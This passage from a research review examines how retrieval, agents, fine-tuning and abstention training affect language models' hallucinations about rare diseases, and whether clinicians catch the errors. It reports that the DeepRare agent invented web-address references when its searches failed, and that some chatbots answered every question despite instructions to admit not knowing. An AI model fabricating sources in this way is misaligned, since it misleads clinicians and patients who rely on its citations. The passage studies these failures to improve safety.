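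The clearest count of hallucinations with and without retrieval comes from a study of chatbots answering questions about cancer. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, put 62 questions in Japanese to six chatbots. Two searched the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review. Two used the top ten Google results, and two had no sources. In each pair, one ran on GPT-4 and the other on GPT-3.5. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained an invented name, incorrect information or an unsupported claim that could cause harm.

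The headline rates are 2% with the curated website, 18% with Google and 39% without retrieval. These are shares of all the questions, including those a chatbot declined. As shares of the answers it actually gave, they look different:

| Source | Questions | Answered | Hallucinated | Share of questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated website | 124 | 52 | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Google | 124 | 80 | 22 | 18% | 28% |
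| None | 124 | 124 | 48 | 39% | 39% |

So about half of Google's apparent benefit came from declining to answer. The curated website still did far better than either alternative.

Half of the questions were on subjects that the website did not cover. The chatbots that used the website declined all of these. The chatbots that used Google answered 38 of 62 and hallucinated in 17 of those answers (45%), a higher rate than the 21 of 62 (34%) for chatbots with no sources. These numbers are small, and the Google chatbots answered only some of the questions, so the two groups are not quite comparable. In one example of how a search can do harm, both Google chatbots named turkey tail when asked which mushroom works best against cancer, although there is no good evidence for it. On subjects that the website did cover, using Google cut the hallucination rate from 44% of answers to 12%.

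Some of the refusals were unjustified. GPT-4 declined nine of the 31 questions that the curated website could have answered, probably because the search missed the right page. All the chatbots were apparently instructed to say if they did not know the answer, but those without sources answered every question.

Nishisako and colleagues work for the centre that runs the website and used the website to confirm errors, which favours the chatbots that read from it. They did not study rare diseases. The nearest equivalent is the set of questions the website did not cover, because reliable pages were scarce for those too. Web search did not make the answers to those questions more reliable.

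### Reading about the right rare disease

In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on the 121 conditions in China's first official list of rare diseases. They gave each model a description of a disease's signs, taken from the national registry, and asked for one main diagnosis and five alternatives. An answer was correct if the disease was among the six. With retrieval, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5 7B rose from 47.9% to 79.3%.

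That is a large gain, but the documents Qwen searched were ChatGPT-4o's own answers to the same 121 descriptions. ChatGPT-4o had scored 90.1%, so about 90% of the answers Qwen could look up were correct. Qwen failed every time the stored answer was wrong. It also misdiagnosed glycogen storage disease, which it had diagnosed correctly without the search, even though the stored answer was right. The experiment is good evidence that a model follows its source, whether the source is true or false, but weak evidence of what a hospital would gain from searching real literature.

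A fairer test used reports from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), an American patient organisation. Wang, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering*, split NORD's reports on 1,324 diseases into seven passages each, on subjects such as causes, symptoms and treatment. They called this collection ReCOP. Their test, ReDis-QA, has 1,360 multiple-choice questions on 205 diseases, selected from existing medical exams. Five small open models answered them:

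| Search method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52.8% |
| ReCOP, by shared words | 57.4% |
| ReCOP, by embeddings | 58.2% |
| ReCOP, by the disease's name | 60.9% |
| PubMed abstracts, by embeddings | 61.1% |
| PubMed and ReCOP together, by embeddings | 63.4% |

Each row uses seven passages per question. The search by name relied on a label that the researchers had attached to each question, which a doctor who does not yet know the diagnosis would not have. The gain of about five points from the two automatic searches is therefore more realistic. The specialised collection was no better than PubMed, though using both helped slightly.

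The printed examples show the kind of error that retrieval can fix. Without retrieval, a model correctly linked achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, to the gene FGFR3 but said the inheritance was recessive. With the NORD passage, it correctly said dominant. But these examples are selected successes, and some of the questions are hardly about rare diseases. For example, one is about which bacterium is the likely cause of meningitis in an unvaccinated child.

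### DeepRare's searches and second thoughts

An agent is a language model that can call other software and decide what to do next from the results. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, built one called DeepRare. A central model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, keeps a memory of what it has found and directs smaller programs, which between them can use more than 40 tools and sources. Given a patient's notes, DeepRare does the following:

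1. It converts the findings into Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms.
2. It searches the web and the medical literature for those findings, looks for similar past patients, and runs existing diagnostic programs.
3. If the patient has had genetic testing, it also ranks the gene variants by how likely they are to cause disease.
4. The central model drafts a list of possible diseases.
5. Software matches each name to an entry in Orphanet or OMIM, and DeepRare searches for information on each disease.
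6. The central model compares the diseases with the patient again. If it rejects all of them, it goes back and gathers more evidence.

DeepRare ranked the right disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases across the test collections, compared with 33.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the best model used alone. DeepRare's design matters more than the choice of model. GPT-4o rose from 26.1% alone to 54.7% inside DeepRare, and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 27.0% to 56.9%.

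The average hides a wide spread. On hospital records from MIMIC-IV, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in only 29% of cases. The benefit also seems smaller for diseases with few patients. Among diseases with at most ten test cases, DeepRare was right more than 80% of the time for 31.8% of them, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. One of its tools retrieves similar past patients, and this helps most where there are many to find, which is seldom true of an ultra-rare disease. (The preprint gives the number of diseases as 3,134, while the version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives 2,919.)

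DeepRare also lists references for its diagnoses. Ten specialists checked the references for 180 cases, with three specialists per case, and judged 95.4% of them accurate. They assessed whether each reference was reliable and relevant to the final diagnosis, which is an easier test than whether it supports a particular claim. The abstract, however, describes the result as agreement on the system's "reasoning chains". Some of the faulty references were web addresses that DeepRare made up when its searches found nothing, even though it was built to prevent hallucination.

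Specialists also reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. They attributed 41% of the failures to giving findings the wrong weight, such as giving a common antibody more weight than a very low enzyme level. In another 38.5%, DeepRare chose a disease that is hard to tell from the right one without a genetic test. They attributed only 2.5% to factual errors in the reasoning. If they are right, few of the errors that remain with retrieval in these cases are plainly factual, and most are errors of judgement.

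### A language model and a ranker together

Ranking programs such as Exomiser and Phenomizer can't invent a disease, and a doctor can see which findings matched the programs' stored profiles. But they miss diseases that a language model would suggest. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) combined ranking programs with language models.

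Phenomizer and the language model each produce a ranked list without seeing the other's. A disease's combined score is

$$s(d) = \frac{w}{\kappa + \text{rank}_{\text{ranker}}(d)} + \frac{1-w}{\kappa + \text{rank}_{\text{model}}(d)}$$

where *w* is the weight given to the ranker for this patient, and κ controls how quickly the score falls further down a list. A disease missing from one list gets nothing from that term. A small neural network sets *w* from 39 measurements, including how many findings the patient has, whether the lists agree, and how well the leading diseases fit their stored profiles.

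For the man with a stiff back and dark urine, the ranker might rank alkaptonuria first and porphyria second, while the language model ranks porphyria first and alkaptonuria fourth. With κ = 0 and equal weights, porphyria wins by 0.75 to 0.625. If the network gives the ranker more weight, with *w* = 0.7, alkaptonuria wins by 0.775 to 0.65.

Before testing this, the researchers found a flaw in the benchmark. The patients in the Phenopacket Store come from published papers, and the HPO's disease profiles draw on many of the same papers. For 74.6% of the cases, the correct disease's profile cited the paper the case came from. When the researchers removed every profile entry supported only by that paper, the share of cases in which Phenomizer ranked the right disease first fell from 44.8% to 12.2%. For LIRICAL, another ranker, the share fell from 48.7% to 17.2%. Removing similar entries from other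 papers made almost no difference.

Reese and colleagues found Exomiser well ahead of every language model on cases from the same collection. The overlap may explain some of that lead, although nobody reran Exomiser with the correction. The correction is also harsh, because for 510 of the 2,227 test cases it deleted the correct disease's whole profile and made the right answer impossible, whereas a real new patient would benefit from the earlier paper. It also doesn't account for papers that the language models may have seen in training.

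With the correction in place, the results were:

| Share of cases with the right disease first | Ranker alone | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store, eight open models (average) | 12.2% | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Phenopacket Store, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| RAMEDIS (metabolic diseases), eight open models (average) | 15.5% | 25.7% | 35.7% |

The network's training data included none of DeepSeek's answers, so a hospital could probably switch language models without retraining the network. On RAMEDIS, a fixed formula that required no training did just as well (35.6%).

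Fusion also filters the language model's suggestions, because software drops any name it can't match to an entry in OMIM. Two clinical experts examined a random sample of 190 unmatched names and classed about half as invalid or hallucinated. For 90.8% of the correct combined diagnoses, the disease was in the ranker's top 100, so a doctor could inspect the matching findings. When the combined system put a disease from outside that list first, it was right only 10.3% of the time, so such a result is a useful warning sign. Fusion doesn't check the language model's statements about a disease's genes or treatment.

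Another approach combines several language models. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the models reason separately about each patient and trained a program to weigh their answers. Using only what a doctor would know at the first visit, RareLens ranked the right disease first in 65.5% of 8,567 cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5. Adding laboratory and imaging results raised GPT-5 alone to 81.0%, so more information about the patient helped it much more than combining models would have.

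For treatment plans, RareLens retrieves information on 1,021 diseases from Orphanet and past cases. Its first recommendation was appropriate in 89.8% of 452 cases, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5. It still made an average of 1.3 inappropriate recommendations per case.

### Training on rare diseases

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It can teach the model a great deal about the diseases in that set, but the benefit is often smaller for diseases outside it.

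*Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINT, a method that starts with a separate program that recognises about 520 genetic diseases from facial photographs and notes. For each training patient, that program listed the ten most likely diseases and the ten least likely. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model, to prefer the likely ones using only the text.

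On notes that software had written from Phenopacket Store records, MINT gave the right diagnosis first in 47.6% of cases for diseases in its training set, compared with 3.4% for the untrained model and 26.5% for retrieval. For diseases outside the training set, MINT was right in 7.0% of cases and retrieval in 13.8%. MINT did worse on these because it had learned to choose from a fixed list, while retrieval can find a page about a disease that the model never trained on.

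The paper also reports that over 99% of MINT's answers were free of hallucination, even for the unfamiliar diseases, where its first choice was wrong 93% of the time. It counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model makes up a disease name or fails to follow the instruction, so a real but wrong disease doesn't count. This definition is a defensible way to separate diagnostic errors from inventions, but a reader who saw only the 99% figure would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

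A much larger model, RareSeek-R1, showed a similar drop. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* describes how its developers trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 149,341 texts about rare diseases and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases from the institution whose data it had trained on, but in only 39.2% of RareBench cases. The two sets of cases differ in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. On the Phenopacket Store, RareSeek-R1 with retrieval from a knowledge graph reached 41.4%, about twice what models alone usually score there.

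*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often made a model worse on rare-disease patients from outside hospitals. Its system, Deep-DxSearch, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search for and compare cases, and this training carried over better to those patients. A skill such as searching applies to any disease, unlike a memorised link between a sign and a particular disease.

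Fine-tuned models can also do well on outside patients. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model that beat the other open models it was compared with, including the far larger DeepSeek-R1, at four outside hospitals. Its developers filled gaps in the training data with synthetic patients based on the known signs of each disease, and performance kept improving as they added more. In a randomised trial, doctors who used RaDaR had a correct diagnosis rate 21.4 percentage points higher than doctors who had only internet search. But synthetic patients are only as accurate as the list of signs used to create them, and for a disorder known from six families, that list may be incomplete or wrong.

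Fine-tuning does worst with arbitrary codes. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 terms from each of three vocabularies, with five wordings of every question. The table gives the share of terms that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards:

| Task | Terms in the training set | Other terms | Other terms it used to get right and now got wrong |
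|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for describing where proteins are found in a cell and what they do. Its codes are as arbitrary as those of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) but appear more often in papers, so the model had probably partly learned some of them already. Training helped with terms the model had not practised only for gene symbols, which resemble the names they stand for, and even there it overwrote some of the model's existing knowledge.

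After twenty passes through the training examples, nearly all the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes were still wrong, whereas a lookup in the HPO's own file would return the right code for every exact match. Knowledge editing, which inserts one fact at a time, teaches the fact but often fails when the question is reworded. Pericharla and colleagues also cite research suggesting that training on wholly unfamiliar facts may encourage hallucination.

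### Teaching a model to decline

Abstention training aims to reduce a model's incentive to guess, but it doesn't teach the model any new medicine. In one version, developers ask the model many questions with known answers, several times each, and train it to reply "I don't know" to those it usually gets wrong. In another, they use reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors, much like the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

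Developers appear able to change how often a model guesses. On the Artificial Analysis test, GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI changed many things between those two models, so abstention training may not be the only cause of the drop.

Suppose that training makes a model decline 60% of the questions it would have got wrong, along with 10% of those it would have got right. The effect depends heavily on how much it knew to begin with:

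| Out of 100 questions | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 90 | 30 |
| Right after training | 81 | 27 |
| Wrong after training | 4 | 28 |
| Declined | 15 | 45 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 5% | 51% |

In this example the training prevents many more errors on rare diseases (42 against 6), yet half of the remaining answers about them are still wrong. The training would probably also be less effective for rare diseases, because developers have few rare-disease questions with known answers to train on, and because in Claude 3.5 Haiku a familiar name was enough to suppress a refusal even when the model lacked the details. Adding a warning about possible errors to the prompt is an easier way to make a model more cautious, but it can have the same side effect of making the model express doubt about true statements.

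### Searching and thinking for longer

Most leading chatbots can now search the web while they answer. This should help most with recent facts, such as a new drug approval, and with names missing from the model's training data. The cancer chatbots are an imperfect guide to how well current search works, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 received one set of Google results and could not search again. A current model can read a page, identify it as coming from a clinic that sells the treatment, and search for a better source. But good sources evidently still matter. When Huang and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.4 to check medical claims, it found fewer errors with Google than with a collection of medical literature.

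Longer reasoning helps with full cases. Zhao and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning consistently diagnosed rare diseases better than the ordinary versions did, and Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting usually reduced hallucination. Model size also matters. Zhong and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model made by training Qwen2.5 7B on DeepSeek-R1's output. It diagnosed 9.9% of the 121 diseases, while the original Qwen diagnosed 47.9%.

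Reasoning works on a full case because each finding rules out some diseases. If every finding halved the possibilities, 13 of them would reduce 8,000 diseases to about one. Real findings overlap and don't divide the possibilities so evenly, but a model can still compare a candidate disease with the patient's findings and reject it if something doesn't fit. For example, it might start with porphyria, reject it because it doesn't explain the stiff back, and move on to alkaptonuria.

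When a model is asked to define an unknown name such as "Convulorrhea", the prompt contains no findings to test a definition against. With more reasoning, the model may just take the word apart, reading "convul-" as convulsions and "-rrhea" as a discharge, and produce a more elaborate false answer. The extra reasoning could help if the model used it to consider whether the condition exists, and GPT-OSS did define fewer invented terms when it reasoned for longer. But if the model then decides that the name might be real, it still has no way to work out what the disease does, so it has to look the name up or decline to answer.

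### Comparing the measures

In the meta-analysis, systems with additions such as retrieval or fine-tuning ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. Four papers tested a system with and without its additions on the same cases, and the additions improved results by 4.5 to 36 points. The figures below can't be added together because the methods overlap. DeepRare, for example, already includes retrieval and repeated reasoning.

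The refusals column is mostly empty because the studies of rare diseases generally asked for a ranked list or a multiple-choice answer, which gave the model no credit for declining. The studies in the table that counted hallucinations did not test rare diseases, so it is unknown how many invented facts about rare diseases any of these measures would prevent.

| Measure | What the study counted | Without | With | Refused answers | Rare diseases tested? |
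|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a curated website (Nishisako and colleagues) | Questions that got a hallucinated answer | 39% | 2% | 58% of questions | No |
| Retrieval from Google (Nishisako and colleagues) | Questions that got a hallucinated answer | 39% | 18% | 35% of questions | No |
| Retrieval from ChatGPT-4o's answers (Zhong and colleagues) | Right disease among six suggestions | 47.9% | 79.3% | Not reported | Yes |
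| ReCOP, searched by disease name (Wang, Ran and colleagues) | Right exam answers | 52.8% | 60.9% | No option to refuse | Yes, loosely defined |
| DeepRare with GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | Right disease ranked first | 26.1% | 54.7% | Not reported | Yes |
| Ranker added to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Jiang, Peng and colleagues) | Right disease ranked first | 16.6% | 21.8% | Not reported | Yes |
| MINT, diseases in its training set (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | Right disease ranked first | 3.4% | 47.6% | Not reported | Yes |
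| MINT, other diseases (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | Right disease ranked first | 13.8% (retrieval instead) | 7.0% | Not reported | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on HPO codes (Pericharla and colleagues) | Right codes | 0.4% | 0.6% | Not reported | Signs of rare diseases |
| GPT-6 Astra in place of GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis) | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 92% | 51% | More, with no loss of accuracy | Not separately |
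| Step-by-step prompting of Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kim and colleagues) | Responses free of hallucination | 87.6% | Over 97% | Not reported | Not separately |

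## Do clinicians and patients notice the errors?

If no software stops a false answer, the reader has to catch it. Few doctors will know that FAH is the wrong gene for alkaptonuria, because most see only a handful of patients with rare diseases in their careers, as Yu and colleagues point out. A reply that names an enzyme, a gene and a reference also sounds as if an expert wrote it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong output more often. Both findings are relevant to rare diseases, where sources are scarce and most readers are non-specialists. Fluent prose may also make people more likely to accept errors, but another review, *Augmentation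 or erosion?*, found no study that had tested this directly.

### Rare blood diseases, before and after the model's list

Yu and colleagues asked seven models for the ten most likely diagnoses for each of their 158 patients with rare blood diseases. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, listed the right disease in 70.3% of cases. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.577. This is the average score across all cases, where a case scores 1 if the right disease is listed first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it is missing. Among only the cases where the right disease was listed, the average is about 0.82, so it was usually at or near the top.

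The admitting doctors' first diagnoses were right, or in the right direction, for 59.5% of the patients. Doctors and models tended to do well on the same patients, with a correlation of 0.65 between the doctors' scores and the models' reciprocal ranks. Doctors are therefore likely to want help with the same patients that models get wrong, though in some cases the doctor was right and the model missed the disease completely.

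In the second part of the study, 28 physicians from the same hospital each diagnosed five of these patients. Seven had just finished residency, seven were attending physicians in other specialties, seven were attending haematologists and seven were consultant haematologists. For each patient, they did the following:

1. They read the admission record and gave a diagnosis.
2. They saw ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 and gave a second diagnosis.
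3. They read the model's explanation and step-by-step reasoning and gave a third.
4. They learned the true diagnosis and rated how useful the model's information had been.

The second diagnoses were significantly better than the first, but the third were no better than the second. The gains were in the two less experienced groups. Neither group of haematologists improved significantly, having started from a high level. Once everyone had seen the list, the haematologists no longer did significantly better than the others.

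The benefit disappeared when the list lacked the right disease (a "biased" response, in the paper's terms). The odds that a physician's second diagnosis failed to improve were 45.9 times as high with such a list as with one that contained the disease. The 95% confidence interval of 6.2 to 5,868 suggests that hardly any physician improved without the right disease on the list. Reading the model's reasoning did not help either, and the odds ratio for the third diagnosis was 54.2.

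These ratios do not mean that the model misled 46 times as many physicians, because they group physicians who kept the same wrong diagnosis with those who dropped a right one, and only the latter were misled. A list that lacked the correct diagnosis could not have helped anyone. The physicians rated these responses much lower, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings are no evidence that they noticed the problem in time. The sample was also small, and nearly half of the participants may have been co-authors, since 13 of the paper's 16 authors completed the questionnaire, according to its note on contributions.

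### Blind spots that doctors and models share

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 42 orthopaedic physicians each diagnose 40 written cases, one for each disease, before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. No physician changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in any of the 1,680 pairs of answers.

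But the physicians had few chances to make that mistake. Claude's first diagnosis was wrong for only four diseases, and all four were among the 17 that most physicians in both groups had misdiagnosed before seeing it. If Claude's errors had been unrelated to the physicians', the chance of this overlap would have been about 3%.

Physicians more often ignored good advice. Claude was right about 36 diseases, so the 42 physicians could have given 1,512 right answers just by following it. Only 1,243 of all their final answers were right, which means that in at least 269 cases a physician gave a wrong answer after seeing the right one at the top of the list.

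The physicians knew the suggestions might be wrong, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also worked without reference books and saw the same cases twice in one day. Li and colleagues did not record why anyone accepted or rejected a suggestion, and they say they cannot tell from their results whether automation bias was present.

### How often do doctors follow wrong advice?

Testing whether doctors rely on wrong advice requires cases where the advice is wrong and the doctor has a fair chance of being right. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, as the first of five ranked possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning.

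When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists' answers matched the wrong diagnosis at these rates:

| What the radiologist saw | Answers matching the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five ranked possibilities | 80.0% |

The last figure is worrying because a ranked list looks like good medical practice. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and the cases differed between formats, so the rows are not directly comparable. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4.

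Radiologists who were shown step-by-step reasoning did best overall, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. Reasoning brought no such gain in the study of blood diseases. This may be because radiologists could check the reasoning against the scan, and standard textbook knowledge was enough for 80% of the cases. A doctor who has never seen Erdheim-Chester disease, one of the nine blood diseases, has much less to check the reasoning against.

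Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared wrong recommendations with error-free ones. A talk announcement from KAUST, a Saudi university, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), appears to report the result, a 14-point drop in accuracy when the model was confidently wrong. But the announcement gives the drop relative to physicians with no AI. That would mean the wrong advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been on their own, whereas a drop relative to error-free advice could mean only that they lost the benefit of good advice. The same announcement reports an earlier trial in which teaching physicians about AI raised their accuracy by 27.5 points, so training can still be worthwhile.

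Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its starting level.

### Who catches the mistakes?

Specialists in rare diseases might notice the errors, as might the many patients who know their own condition better than their family doctor does. Some evidence suggests that expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard risk categories. They believed that a new AI product had suggested the categories, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

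| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. A smaller simulation with 20 trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected against automation bias, with odds among the more senior trainees about a tenth of those among the junior ones. Neither experiment involved rare diseases, and the mammogram suggestions came without the fluent explanation that a language model supplies.

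Sometimes a generalist can catch the error too. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 patients with suspected genetic heart disease. Two general cardiologists, one with AMIE and one without, assessed each patient using the test reports and the original scans and traces. Specialists who did not know which assessments had involved AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it.

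The cardiologists reported a probable hallucination of clinical importance in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE generated a claim that the patient had an abnormal excess of muscle strands in the heart's main pumping chamber. When the cardiologist questioned the claim, AMIE retracted it because the imaging report did not mention the finding. This was an intrinsic hallucination, so the cardiologist could catch it by checking the report, without being an expert on genetic heart disease.

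The 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that the nine cardiologists noticed, so the true rate could be higher. They also labeled some diagnoses as hallucinations when they merely disagreed with them. AMIE can search for information, and its developers had adapted it to this specialty, so the results may not apply to an ordinary chatbot. Many of the researchers work for Google.

### Twelve studies, without patients as judges

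A parent who has looked after a child with a rare disorder for ten years may know the gene, the usual drug and the names of the main researchers, and could well spot an error that a general doctor would miss. A person diagnosed yesterday, or not yet diagnosed, cannot spot such an error.

Researchers have barely tested whether clinicians or patients notice the errors. *An Underexplored Frontier*, a review by Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), found 12 studies of language models used to inform patients about rare diseases, all published in 2024 or 2025. An earlier review of patient education in medicine generally had found 201. The conditions in the 12 studies included narcolepsy, sarcoma, familial Mediterranean fever and 28 rare kidney diseases. By the 2026 review's count, all 12 studies used a ChatGPT model, three also used Gemini and two used Perplexity. Only one connected a model to a rare-disease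 database.

In a typical study, researchers wrote questions, put them to a chatbot and had clinicians rate the answers. ChatGPT's accuracy was roughly 70 to 100%. The number of studies that measured accuracy is eight in the review's results section but ten in its discussion. Far fewer studies looked at whether patients could understand the answers, and only two considered empathy. Two studies included patient advocates or community representatives among the judges, but Zhan and colleagues call the absence of patients themselves a fundamental blind spot.

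If a chatbot is 80% accurate, a patient who asks ten questions can expect two faulty answers, and these studies don't show whether the patient would notice. The studies' questions may also differ from the ones patients ask, because only three studies based them on material from patient organisations or health websites. Nine studies were entirely in English, including one on familial Mediterranean fever, which mainly affects people who speak Turkish, Arabic or Hebrew.

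A direct test would give patients and carers answers containing known errors and count how many they questioned. It could compare people who have lived with a disease for years with people who have just learned of it.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Readers are probably worst at noticing omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives the best indication of how much omissions matter. Like the orthodontic audit, its benchmark grades errors by their potential harm. It uses 100 written questions from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford, each with ten variants that change details without changing the right advice. The latest version, from 2026, tests 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

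For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that an answer should recommend the action, and a rating of 3 or less means that it should not. An error counts as potentially severe in two situations:

- The answer omits an action that all three physicians rated 9.
- The answer recommends an action that all three rated 1.

If the three did not all agree that the harm was severe, the error drops to a lower grade.

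By this definition, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, depending on the model or tool. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing at all would have potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than doing nothing.

Some of the omissions may be less serious than they sound. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it, and many of the missing actions concerned counselling or follow-up. Most of the cases were not urgent, and the researchers did not choose them for rarity.

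In a randomised experiment, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for some of the same cases. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but lower than many models did alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and GPT-5.4 missed some that they had thought of. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have produced better scores than either achieved separately. Physicians who used the model sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average.

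An omission is harder for a doctor to notice than a false statement because the doctor has to think of the missing action independently. This is especially difficult with an unfamiliar disease, since the doctor may have asked the model because they didn't know what to do.

### Why injuries are hard to count

No patient received the advice tested in NOHARM, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading its percentages as rates of real clinical events. The other experiments also used written cases or past records, so they document mistakes by doctors and models but not harm to patients.

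Incident reports include an error only if somebody recognises that the answer was wrong, knows that it came from a chatbot, connects it with what happened to the patient and then reports it. Each of these steps is less likely with a rare disease. If a patient accepts a chatbot's wrong explanation and puts off seeing a specialist, the delay may look no different from the long wait for a diagnosis that many people with rare diseases have anyway. Most of the clinicians in Kim and colleagues' survey said they had encountered a medical hallucination, but they too could report only the ones they had recognised.

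A well-documented report could show that a particular answer contributed to an injury, especially if it included the full conversation. It could not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and were not harmed. A lack of reports would also not show that the answers were safe.
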